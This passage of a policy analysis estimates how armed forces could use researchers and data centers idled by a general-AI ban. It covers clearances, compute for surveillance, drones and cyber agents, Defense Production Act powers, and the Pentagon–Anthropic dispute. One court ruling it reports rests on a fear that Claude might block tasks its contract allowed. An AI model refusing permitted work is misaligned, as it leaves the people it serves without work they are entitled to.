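Reforms for companies look more promising, though they are very new. In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology firms, announced a plan to address the sponsorship problem. A startup would describe its products, and if DCSA approved the company, DIU would hold a facility clearance for it for more than a year. The startup could then join classified discussions before winning a major contract. A DCSA official said that a faster process for such startups, which runs checks in parallel, had already cut their waits five- to sixfold (Vincent, 2026,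 *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*), but this is hard to check without a starting figure. DCSA aims to finish 90% of its company checks within 14 days, but it doesn't expect the new computer system supporting this goal to be fully running until late 2027.

The Pentagon is also adding secure rooms. In September it announced about 50 mobile SCIFs for companies that can't afford their own (Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026, *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors*). DIU's *Bridge Program* offers shared classified sites in more than a dozen cities and aims to get networks and software approved within weeks, though so far only for companies in DIU's portfolio. A startup that used all these programs might have its facility clearance and a secure room within a few months. Its new engineers would still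 need personal clearances, which these programs don't speed up.

### What would happen to 100 researchers

Suppose 100 idled researchers living in the United States accept offers from defense contractors on the same day, and none already has a clearance. The table shows what would happen to them over the next year. The middle column uses the citizenship guess given above, and the outer columns show how much the result could vary.

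| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 35 | 50 | 65 |
| Permanent residents and protected persons | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| People on temporary visas | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Share of the top two groups who start within a month | 40% | 67% | 85% |
| **Unclassified weapons work after one month** | **24** | **50** | **72** |
| Share of citizens with a sponsor within three months | 60% | 80% | 90% |
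| Share of those cleared and at work by month 12 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| **Classified work after one year** | **13** | **32** | **53** |

The monthly figure allows for notice periods and slow hiring. It excludes people on temporary visas, although a few might do work that export controls don't cover. For classified work, if a sponsor files after three months, nine months remain for the clearance, slightly more than the average Top Secret wait. The percentages for sponsorship and clearance are judgments that allow for refusals, people who give up, and cleared people who have no secure room or network to use.

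If half of the 32 people in the middle column got interim clearances, about 16 could see Secret material within the first few months. People who need Top Secret data would start later, and all of them would then need the learning time given earlier. A cyber researcher cleared in month nine might begin useful classified work around month 10 to 12, and a drone engineer a year or more after that.

The high column is more likely if only citizens apply for defense jobs, or if the government gives these clearance cases priority. The low column is more likely if the ban mostly idles recent immigrants, or if it sends researchers to new companies instead of established contractors.

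### Britain and China

Britain's rules would exclude fewer foreigners. Applicants for its middle level of vetting, called Security Check, normally need about five years of residence in the country, and the clearance does not in itself require British citizenship. Applicants for the highest level usually need ten years, and many sensitive posts, including those at the intelligence agencies, are open only to citizens. A foreign researcher at Google DeepMind in London might therefore qualify for some classified work that a colleague with the same background couldn't do in California.

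The citizenship barrier would matter least in China, since Chinese labs employ mostly Chinese citizens. Sheehan and Zhuang also see signs that more of the country's best AI researchers are staying there instead of moving to the United States. There is no public information on how long Chinese vetting takes, but even if it is equally slow, a larger share of China's idled researchers would still be eligible for secret work.

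## What could defense programs do with idle data centers?

By the estimates above, a ban like MIRI's might leave 0.6 to 7.5 million H100-equivalents without adequate civilian work. Training narrow AI would probably use less than 2% of them, even at the low estimate. Running finished models could use far more, especially if armed forces used existing general models for engineering and analysis. Defense programs would first have to get the machines approved for classified data and find the money to rent them.

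### Training narrow systems

The table compares the training compute of several narrow systems with that of general models. The last column is based on an assumed H100 speed of about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 40% of its peak in a common 16-bit number format.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's experimental driving models (2025) | 10^18 to over 10^20 | Under 1 to over 70 |
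| ResNet-50, an image recognizer (2015) | 3 × 10^18 | 2 |
| AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures (2021) | 3 × 10^21 | 2,100 |
| iGPT-L, an image model (2020) | 6.5 × 10^21 | 4,500 |
| AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go (2017) | Over 10^23 | Over 69,000 |
| *MIRI's ceiling* | *10^24* | *694,000* |
| GPT-4, a general model (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 14 million |
| Grok-3, a general model (2025) | Over 10^26 | Over 69 million |

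These figures are rough, because Epoch AI considers even its most confident estimates of training compute accurate only within a factor of three. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists AlphaGo Zero among the first two systems to pass 10^23 FLOP. The GPT-4 figure comes from the same paper, which puts the open model Falcon-180B at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of GPT-4's total. Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP. The forum post *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* derives the iGPT-L figure from about 2,500 days of work on an older Nvidia chip. The ResNet-50 and AlphaFold 2 figures follow from their published designs and training times.

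Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained the driving models, 84 in all, at the driverless-car company Waymo for *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). The models predict how nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians will move, and plan the car's own path. The largest has 118 million parameters, compared with hundreds of billions in a frontier model.

Some narrow models take much more compute to train. Epoch AI finds that leading protein language models, which learn from biological sequences in general, take about ten times the training compute of specialized models such as AlphaFold. One of them, ESM3, took about 10^24 FLOP in 2024, which is at MIRI's ceiling. But such models are exceptions. Of the 81 models above 10^23 FLOP that Rahman and colleagues could confirm by early 2024, only seven had learned from something other than language, such as images, audio or games.

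At the assumed speed, a training run at MIRI's ceiling takes 694,000 chip-hours. That is 29 days on 1,000 chips or 7 hours on 100,000. The run times given earlier are about 2.5 times shorter because MIRI assumes a faster 8-bit format. If a defense ministry took over all 600,000 chips in the low estimate, it could finish about 21 of these runs a day.

No defense ministry has enough models to train to use all the idle chips. Suppose a very ambitious one did 1,000 training runs a year at 10^22 FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft allows without approval, and another 100 at the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The smaller runs would occupy about 800 chips all year, and the larger ones about 7,900. Failed experiments could double or triple that total, but it would still be a small fraction of the idle chips.

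The ministry might use cheap chips to train larger models. Baniodeh and colleagues found that their driving models improved steadily with more training compute and failed less often in simulated traffic. A drone program could reasonably hope for similar gains. But even 100 times the compute used to train Waymo's larger driving models would be only about 10^22 FLOP, or 6,900 chip-hours.

Defense programs would run short of training data before they ran short of chips. Baniodeh and colleagues found that, for a given amount of training compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed correspondingly more examples. They suspect that a model has to see a lot of ordinary driving before it meets enough unusual situations. Waymo had 447,000 hours of driving by its own safety drivers. Few militaries have comparable data for drones under jamming, and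 renting a data center wouldn't supply it.

A ban with a higher compute limit would allow military training runs big enough to matter. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which cap training compute, at levels from 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's proposal) to 10^27 FLOP. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy 100,000 H100s for more than nine months. But under that cap, labs could also keep training models several times larger than Grok-3, so far fewer chips would be idle.

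### Watching cameras and reading messages

Surveillance needs chips continuously because new video and messages keep arriving. The number of chips depends mainly on how closely the software analyzes them.

Suppose a narrow detector needs 10^11 operations to search one video frame for people and vehicles, and checks five frames a second. Running it on a million cameras would take 5 × 10^17 operations per second. If an H100 does 2 × 10^14 useful operations per second on this kind of work, half the rate assumed for training, the job would take 2,500 chips, or one for every 400 cameras. Decompressing the video might double the number of chips.

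A general model that describes what is happening in each scene needs far more computation than the detector. If it uses 30 billion parameters per token and each image takes 1,000 tokens, one frame requires about 6 × 10^13 operations. Processing one frame a second from the same million cameras would take 300,000 chips. A sensible design would use the detector to choose the 1% of frames that deserve a closer look, reducing the total for both models to about 5,500 chips.

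At that rate, a state with 100 million cameras would need 550,000 chips, nearly all the chips in the low estimate. China is the obvious candidate, but it is short of AI chips, and the United States has no comparable government camera network.

Processing intercepted communications takes fewer chips. By a similar calculation, fewer than 1,000 chips could transcribe a million phone calls at once with a speech model of 1.5 billion parameters. About 1,700 could run 10 billion short messages a day through the 30-billion-parameter model. Some agencies may already have that many, and more chips wouldn't help them read messages they can't collect or decrypt.

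Human attention is also scarce. If each of a million cameras produced one false alarm a day and a person took 30 seconds to dismiss it, the false alarms alone would occupy more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts. A surveillance program might put a glut of compute to good use by cutting the number of false alarms.

### Simulated flights

A defense program could use idle data centers to train drone software in thousands of simulated flights at once, without crashing real drones. AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a similar way, entirely by playing against itself. But a computer can simulate Go perfectly because the game has exact rules, and wind, smoke and jamming are much harder to simulate.

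Waymo's tests give a rough idea of how much computing a simulation needs. Baniodeh and colleagues simulated 30-second scenes in which the planner made ten decisions a second and considered 128 possible paths each time. With a model the size of their largest, each scene would take around 1.3 × 10^14 operations. Small models run inefficiently on big chips, so an H100 might do only 4 × 10^13 useful operations per second and finish a scene in a little over three seconds, about nine times faster than real time.

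A drone simulator would also have to generate realistic camera images and model the air and the radio signals. If that took ten times as much computing, one chip could simulate roughly one drone in real time, and 10,000 chips could provide almost 80 million flight hours a year. Most programs would be limited by their simulator's realism long before they used that many hours. They might prefer other hardware for part of the work, because the H100 lacks the dedicated circuits that graphics chips use to trace light.

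MIRI's draft could restrict training drones in simulation more than the small size of drone models suggests. Scher and colleagues count reinforcement learning and self-play as training, so even a small drone model that learned by trial and error could reach 10^22 FLOP. They don't specify whether the computation used to run the simulator counts toward the limit. Testing a finished drone in the same simulator would not count.

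### Weapons physics

Defense laboratories also use supercomputers to simulate explosions, airflow around missiles and the aging of nuclear warheads. Many AI chips are poorly suited to this work, even though an AI data center looks a lot like a supercomputer.

Physics simulations often need 64-bit numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Neural networks can use much less precise arithmetic, so chip designers have devoted a growing share of each new chip to 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit operations. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 can do up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second. Its B300, released in 2025, can do just over one trillion, although it is more than twice as fast as the H100 at the 16-bit arithmetic used in AI.

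El Capitan, the supercomputer that American nuclear-weapons scientists use, has sustained about 1.8 × 10^18 such operations per second. At 60% of peak speed, matching it would take around 45,000 H100s or about 2.5 million B300s. Counting idle chips in H100-equivalents therefore greatly overstates what newer chips could contribute to this work.

Software can work around the problem by combining several low-precision operations into a high-precision one, which works best for multiplying large tables of numbers. Some calculations tolerate less precise arithmetic, and others depend more on how fast a chip can read its memory, which AI chips do very quickly. Laboratories can also train a neural network to imitate a slow simulation, then use the original simulation only to check promising designs. All of this requires rewriting code that took decades to develop and test, so defense work would not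 fill a data center within months of a ban.

A treaty might make the newest chips even less useful for physics. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors limit numerical precision to separate AI from other work. If inspectors allowed a site to run only 64-bit arithmetic, its H100s could still do worthwhile physics, but its B300s would be nearly useless.

### Existing models as engineers and analysts

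Armed forces employ many people to write software, compare bids, translate documents and summarize reports. General models can already do much of this work, and MIRI's draft would still allow this use. Running models for such work is probably the only military use that could occupy hundreds of thousands of chips in the United States.

Epoch AI's estimates of inference capacity, described earlier, imply that one H100-equivalent can produce between 60 and 2,500 tokens per second with a large open model. If the Pentagon gave an AI agent to each of its 695,000 civilian employees, and each agent wrote 50 tokens per second around the clock, the agents would need 14,000 to 560,000 H100-equivalents. The real figure would probably be near the bottom of that range or below it, since most agents would be idle at night and while waiting for instructions.

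Cyber operations could expand further, because an agency can run many copies of a model on different software and check automatically whether an attack works. A million agents searching for flaws nonstop would take 20,000 to 800,000 H100-equivalents. The early results would be the most valuable, because the agents would later find mostly minor flaws or ones the agency already knew about.

Analysts' reports are harder to check. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that US commanders nearly sent a strike team to seize a Chinese cargo ship after a chatbot invented a manifest that included nuclear weapons, an incident that became public in September 2026. A military that ran ten times as many AI analysts without more people to check their work would also get more mistakes of this kind.

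The table collects the estimates. They measure what a program could use if it had the data, staff and budget, so they are not forecasts of what it would buy.

| Military use | Size of the program | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Training narrow AI | 1,000 small and 100 ceiling-size runs a year | 9,000 |
| Camera surveillance | A million feeds, with closer looks at 1% of frames | 5,500 |
| Intercepted communications | A million calls at once and 10 billion messages a day | 2,700 |
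| Drone simulation | Almost 80 million flight hours a year | 10,000 |
| Weapons physics | One more El Capitan, built from H100s | 45,000 |
| Office and engineering agents | One for each Pentagon civilian | 14,000–560,000 |
| Cyber agents | A million at once | 20,000–800,000 |

The first five uses add up to about 72,000 H100-equivalents, or 12% of the low estimate of idle chips. Agents make up the rest of military demand, and their token use is so uncertain that the total could be from about 100,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Even the upper figure is less than a fifth of the high estimate of idle chips.

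### Approval, power and rent

An idle commercial data center would need government authorization before it could handle classified data. The Pentagon sorts cloud services into impact levels by the data they may hold. Level 2 covers public information, Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive unclassified data, and Level 6 covers data classified up to Secret. Intelligence agencies have their own rules for Top Secret work. At every level, an official has to authorize the system after assessors examine its design, software and staff.

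Technicians who maintain the machines need clearances for classified work, so the delays described in the previous section apply to them as well as to researchers. The owner also has to control who enters the building and install approved encryption on every network link that leaves it. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle already run classified clouds for the US government and could copy an approved design into another building. An operator that has served only AI labs would have no approved design to start from.

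Isolation is especially troublesome in frontier data centers because their chips often share one very fast network. If a ministry wanted a tenth of the chips for Secret work, the owner would have to give that tenth its own switches, storage and cables. Taking over a whole building would be simpler, but the ministry would then need enough work for all its chips. Staff would also need an approved way to bring models and updates into the isolated network.

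A reasonable guess is that an experienced operator could offer idle chips for unclassified military work within a few weeks, for sensitive unclassified work in three to nine months, and for Secret work in nine to 18 months. Top Secret work could take two years. A newcomer might need twice as long for sensitive or classified work. Much of the drone simulation could therefore start soon after a ban, but intelligence analysis would have to wait.

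Location would matter less for most of these uses. A training run doesn't need to be near a battlefield, and an analyst can wait an extra tenth of a second for an answer. But the Pentagon would be reluctant to put secrets in an American company's data center in the Persian Gulf, and a building beside a public road is harder to guard than one on a base. Armed forces also care about blackouts more than most tenants do. *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the Army wants companies that build data centers on its bases to be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails.

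Someone would also have to pay to use the chips. At the 15 cents per chip-hour estimated earlier, electricity for 100,000 H100s costs about $130 million a year. Renting them at a distressed rate of 50 cents per chip-hour, including electricity, would cost $440 million a year. At that rate, renting all the chips in the low estimate would cost $2.6 billion a year, and renting all those in the high estimate would cost $33 billion. The Pentagon could probably find $2.6 billion by delaying other purchases, but it would need Congress to approve anything close to $33 billion.

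### What the armed forces rent and build now

The American government already buys a lot of computing from the companies that would own the idle chips. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, is worth up to $9 billion through 2028. The CIA has had a separate contract with those four companies and IBM since 2020, which could be worth tens of billions of dollars over 15 years. Both contracts cover ordinary storage and software as well as AI, so the totals are a poor measure of how many AI chips the agencies use.

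In November 2025 Amazon said it would spend up to $50 billion on about 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers, including in its Secret and Top Secret regions. That much power could run about 690,000 H100s, allowing for servers and cooling. Newer chips do more per watt, so the finished capacity could exceed a million H100-equivalents. Amazon evidently expects government demand at least as large as the low estimate of idle chips.

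Amazon planned to start building in 2026 to meet that demand, so much of the capacity was still years away. If a ban idled its commercial data centers, Amazon might convert some of them and cancel part of the new construction. The government would get its computing sooner, but not necessarily more of it.

The Army is trying to get computing power in exchange for land. 李, in *以土地换算力* ("Trading land for computing power"), cites the Financial Times on the Army's first two projects, each worth about $2 billion. The investment firm Carlyle would build on 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data-center company CyrusOne on 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The companies would pay for everything, including eventual demolition, and the Army would receive computing power instead of rent. The first site is due to open in fiscal year 2027 and the second in 2029.

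These projects are smaller than their acreage suggests. At 2025 prices of roughly $31,000 per H100, $2 billion would buy about 64,000 chips, with nothing left over for buildings or power. The two sites together might therefore have at most a fifth as many chips as the low estimate of idle chips, and the Army would get only a share of them.

In November 2026 the Army offered land at nine more bases. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that the leases would last 25 years, with bids due by January 18, 2027. The Army prefers a power plant and a data center together, will consider a power plant alone, and will reject a data center alone. Electricity seems to concern the Army at least as much as chips do. The Air Force has invited similar proposals for at least eight bases, according to 李.

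A general-AI ban would undermine these deals. Developers accept them because they expect to sell most of the computing to commercial customers, and few would build a new data center in the desert while existing ones stood half empty. The Army might then have to pay cash for computing it had hoped to get in exchange for land. But cheap existing sites would spare the Army years of construction and some local opposition. Cook cites an August 2026 poll in which about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area.

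### What inspectors could stop

In the treaty case, the armed forces could still use idle chips for almost everything in the table, but they would struggle to do it secretly. Under MIRI's draft, each country would have 120 days to hand over a register of its chip clusters, listing their locations and serial numbers, and would have to update it every 90 days. The Army might find on-site inspection especially hard to accept at Dugway, where it tests defenses against chemical and biological weapons.

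Some checks reveal less than others. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favor limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly among themselves but have only a slow connection to the outside. That connection is fast enough for a model's text but not for a big training run. Inspectors would need access to the hardware but not the code, so an intelligence agency could keep its prompts and documents secret.

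This method would suit office and cyber agents well. It would not affect most narrow training, because 128 H100s can complete a run of 10^22 FLOP on their own in a little over two days. A run at the ceiling would take the same chips more than seven months.

Camera surveillance would be a problem, however. A group of 128 chips that handled 400 cameras per chip would receive about 100 gigabits of video per second, assuming 2 megabits per camera. The same group running a language model might need only 10 megabits per second. A bandwidth limit set for text would block the video, but raising it enough to admit the video might leave room for forbidden training. A link that carried plenty of data in but very little out might allow the surveillance while preventing the training, since chips in a joint training run have to send a lot of data as well as receive it.

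Rerunning a sample of a data center's declared jobs would reveal more, but Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to build a facility that rival governments would both trust to do this. Including classified intelligence in the sample would make it even harder. They also warn that several modest data centers could be combined for one large run, so inspectors might have to monitor even relatively small military sites.

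Inspectors would find it hardest to check what existing models were working on. Scher and colleagues write that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. A thousand agents designing a missile and a thousand agents looking for better training methods could use the same chips, power and bandwidth. Rivals would have good reason to suspect a large military site full of AI engineers, so they might agree to cap the size of such sites.

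In the one-country case, with no foreign inspectors, the defense ministry would be limited mainly by money, approvals and how much useful work it could find for the chips. Those limits would be much looser if the legislature also exempted the ministry from the ban, because it could then use the chips for general AI, as their owners had intended. At the assumed speed, the 600,000 H100s in the low estimate could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about seven weeks, so a single military project to build a better general model could occupy all of them.

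A company pause would also leave the armed forces free to rent chips, but few would become available. A lab that expected to resume training in six weeks would use its spare chips for customers or research, and it would have little chance of getting a classified system approved before it needed the chips back.

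## Could a government conscript the people or the data centers?

The estimates so far assume that researchers choose their jobs and that armed forces rent chips from willing owners, but a government could also try to compel them. In the United States, the government could legally compel the use of data centers much more easily than the work of researchers. Chinese law allows the government to compel both, but its strongest powers require a formal mobilization. In either country, buying idle computing capacity would usually be simpler than seizing it.

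### The Defense Production Act

The main American power comes from the Defense Production Act (DPA), passed in 1950 during the Korean War. One section, *Priority in contracts and orders* (50 U.S.C. 4511), lets the president do two things.

The president can require companies to fill defense orders first. Suppose a cloud company has promised 20,000 chips to a bank and a retailer, and the Pentagon then places a priority order, called a rated order, for 15,000 of them. The company has to accept the order and serve the Pentagon first, while the other customers wait. The Pentagon still pays, and the company may not charge it more than it would charge other customers. Most rated orders are routine, and the Pentagon places around 300,000 a year.

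The president can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defense. In principle, the president could, for example, reserve a tenth of every large data center for military work. Law professor Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the government used this power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War but has barely used it since, so courts have said little about its limits.

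The power to put defense orders first excludes "contracts of employment", so the president can't use it to order a researcher to take a job at a missile contractor. The government could order a lab to adapt a model for the Navy, because that is a service a company sells. But the order would bind only the company, so its engineers could still resign.

Data center owners would have less protection. A Commerce Department regulation normally lets a firm reject a rated order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform. This is little help to a cloud company, which rents out chips every day. The same regulation gives a better excuse to a company that has used all its chips itself for at least two years, so Meta, which built most of its data centers for its own services, could object more plausibly than Amazon. But the Commerce Department can override such refusals, and willfully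 disobeying an order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

The president can no longer take a building under the Defense Production Act. Congress let the act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during a labor dispute without authority from Congress. The 1948 draft law still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses an order for "articles or materials" for the armed forces, but Congress had factories in mind, and it is doubtful that rented computing counts.

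### Will the law still be in force?

As of December 5, 2026, most of the DPA is due to expire on December 11. The previous deadline was September 30. The text of a stopgap budget bill included an extension of the act (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap became law in early September and runs to December 11.

As of November 30, Congress had not agreed on what would follow, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). Senator Mike Rounds expected another stopgap lasting until February or March, and the White House reportedly suggested March 31. The last stopgap extended the DPA, so the next one probably will too.

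A lapse in the act would matter less than it sounds. The act lapsed for several weeks in the fall of 2025 and for ten months from October 1990, including the entire Gulf War air and ground campaign. During the earlier lapse, President George H. W. Bush used older statutes to give military orders priority. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies can't issue new rated contracts during a lapse, though they can arguably place new rated orders under contracts that already have a rating. The section that protects companies from liability for obeying a DPA order never expires.

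Congress may also narrow the act. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April would extend the act to 2031 but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would also limit control of any material in the civilian market to one year, plus an extension of up to 180 days.

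Presidents declare national emergencies fairly often, so requiring a declaration wouldn't stop a determined one. Declaring an emergency would be more awkward in the treaty case, because the president would have just signed an agreement meant to make the country safer.

### The Pentagon threatens Anthropic

The Pentagon came close to using the DPA against a frontier lab in February 2026. Its contract with Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, defense secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On February 24, he met Dario Amodei and threatened to invoke the DPA unless Anthropic agreed to the change by February 27.

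In an analysis published the next day, Rozenshtein distinguished two demands the Pentagon might have made. The milder one was for the same Claude without the contract's restrictions. The government could argue that this was an existing product on different terms, and that the allocation power lets the president set those terms. Anthropic could reply that it sold unrestricted Claude to nobody, so this would be a new product. Rozenshtein thought neither argument was sure to win, but that the breadth of the allocation power somewhat favored the government.

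The harsher demand was to retrain Claude so that it would no longer refuse certain tasks. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the DPA doesn't clearly say that the government can force a company to make one. The government could point to the act's definition of services, which includes developing critical technology, but courts are wary of officials who claim vast powers from vague wording. Rozenshtein compares the demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those attempts, though the FBI was relying on a weaker law than the DPA. Forced retraining might also violate Anthropic's freedom of speech, if courts treat decisions about training as expression.

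An order for idle chips would raise few of these problems. The Pentagon would want ordinary computing, which the owner already sells, and nobody would have to redesign anything. The government would therefore have a stronger case against a data center owner than it had against Anthropic.

### From forcing a sale to refusing to buy

The Pentagon never tested its theory in court. Anthropic refused the new terms on February 26. The next day Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage military systems. The same day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion, the formal decision came on March 3, and the order to remove Claude from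 Pentagon systems within 180 days came on March 6.

The Pentagon threatened to force Anthropic to sell to it, then within days refused to buy. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the two positions are hard to reconcile, since the DPA threat implied the military couldn't do without Claude. The Pentagon also wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months during the changeover.

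Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The California case concerns 10 U.S.C. 3252 and the Washington case concerns 41 U.S.C. 4713, according to the company's appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic has won so far in California, where a judge suspended the supply chain risk designation in March and ruled in August that it was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

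The Washington case has gone the other way. On April 8, the federal appeals court refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed limited financial harm to one company against court interference in how the military gets AI during an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On September 25, they upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to block tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

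On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018. The case was still open in late November, and for now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

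The Pentagon was slow to replace Claude. Its technology chief said in September that 90% of its classified AI work had moved to other suppliers (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials expected to finish by October, about a month after the 180-day deadline. The switch was possible because the Pentagon had other suppliers. Contract records show the military also dealing with OpenAI, Google and xAI (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

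These rulings concern whom the Pentagon may refuse to buy from. It is still unclear whether the Pentagon can force an AI company to sell, though Trump has cited the Defense Production Act (DPA) as a way to control AI threats. Phillips quotes experts who warn that nobody has tested such powers on frontier models (*Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, 2026).

Still, the episode is fairly good evidence about idle data centers. The administration was angry enough to blacklist an American company, yet it switched suppliers instead of issuing a DPA order. After a ban, many more suppliers would have spare computing capacity.

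A threat might work better on a financially weaker company. Rozenshtein notes that officials can sometimes get what they want just by having a power available. Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer, but the owner of a half-empty data center with debts to pay might not risk refusing.

### Is idle capacity easier to take?

Idle chips would be easier to take than busy ones, but a government would also have less need to take them.

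If the Pentagon claimed 100,000 chips that were serving hospitals, banks and programmers, those customers would lose service and complain to Congress. They would have trouble suing the data center's owner, because the Defense Production Act (DPA) protects companies that obey orders issued under it. Taking idle chips would displace no customers, and some owners would welcome a tenant. A lab still paying rent on chips it couldn't use might hope a government order would end its lease.

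The government would owe money in either case. A rated order is a purchase at the normal price, and the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, usually market value, when the government takes private property. At $2 an hour each, 100,000 H100s cost about $1.75 billion a year, four times the cost at the distressed rate used earlier. A court would probably award something near the going rate, so seizing idle chips would save little over renting them.

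The government could have to pay more than market rent to take over busy data centers. During World War II, the US Army took over a commercial laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, for more than three years, and the company lost its customers. In 1949 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to compensate the company for the lost value of its delivery routes as well as the use of its plant. A cloud company with busy data centers could make a similar claim, but one with idle data centers would have few customers to lose.

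The power to put defense orders first is meant for shortages, and a half-empty data center can take defense orders without delaying others. A glut could also weaken the legal case for allocation. The Defense Production Act allows the president to control the general civilian market for a material only if it is scarce and the military can't otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. Government lawyers could reply that this limit mentions only materials, while computing is a service. Even so, it would be odd to argue that chips were scarce while millions sat idle.

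Compulsion would be most useful against an owner who refused military work on principle, or who left chips idle in the hope of higher rents. The Pentagon might also want a particular building with good security and its own power plant, even if civilians were using half of it. In each case, the government would need the owner's technicians to keep the machines running. The largest cloud companies also run the government's classified clouds, so officials would have a strong reason to avoid a fight with them.

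### Could the United States draft researchers?

The US government cannot currently draft anyone, because its power to call up men expired in 1973 and Congress would have to restore it. Even then, the existing system would reach few frontier AI researchers. It covers men aged 18 to 25, starts with 20-year-olds, and excludes women and men on temporary work visas.

A draft of specialists would suit the purpose better, and Congress authorized one for doctors in 1950. The Selective Service System, which would run a draft, still keeps a standby plan to draft male and female health workers as old as their mid-forties. In 2003 its officials proposed registering people up to age 34 and recording skills such as computing and foreign languages, but the Pentagon did not take up the idea. In 2020 a national commission on military service suggested a reserve of people with critical skills who volunteer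 to be on call.

Congress could probably draft AI researchers into the military without violating the Constitution. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1918 that it doesn't prohibit a military draft. The Army could then assign the researchers to a cyber unit. Green-card holders could be drafted too, although most couldn't get a security clearance for the work.

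Forcing civilians to work for a private contractor would be much harder to defend. The Supreme Court has struck down laws that made it a crime to quit a job while in debt to the employer. Congress has also been reluctant to draft people for civilian work. In 1945, while the country was still fighting Germany and Japan, the House passed a bill to keep men aged 18 to 45 in essential war work, but the Senate rejected the final version.

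Drafted researchers might not do good work. A commander can see whether a soldier is digging a trench, but it is hard to tell whether a researcher has run out of ideas or is holding them back. The Manhattan Project suggests that this problem is not always serious. The Army assigned drafted scientists and technicians to the project through its Special Engineer Detachment, and by 1945 well over 1,000 of them were working at Los Alamos. They did much useful work, but most Americans supported that war, and many of the draftees would otherwise have gone into combat. A draft after a peacetime ban would have neither advantage.

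Reserve commissions are a more practical way to compel people to serve. Nobody has to accept one, but in a national emergency the president can order reservists to active duty for up to two years. The Army's reserve unit for technology executives started with only four members, so it would have to be much larger to matter. The Defense Production Act also provides for a pool of industry executives the government could call into service, but its members are volunteers.

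The government would probably mainly pressure employers. It could give a lab a rated contract to adapt models for military use, and the lab would then have to staff it. Engineers could still refuse or leave, but they would have fewer other jobs to choose from than before the ban, and a small cyber project would need only a few volunteers.

### China's mobilization laws

The Chinese state has broader powers over property and people. The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the country's top legislative committee order a full or partial mobilization when sovereignty, unity, territory or security is threatened. A revised defense law, in force since 2021, extended these grounds to include threats to China's "development interests", a phrase vague enough to cover a rival's lead in AI.

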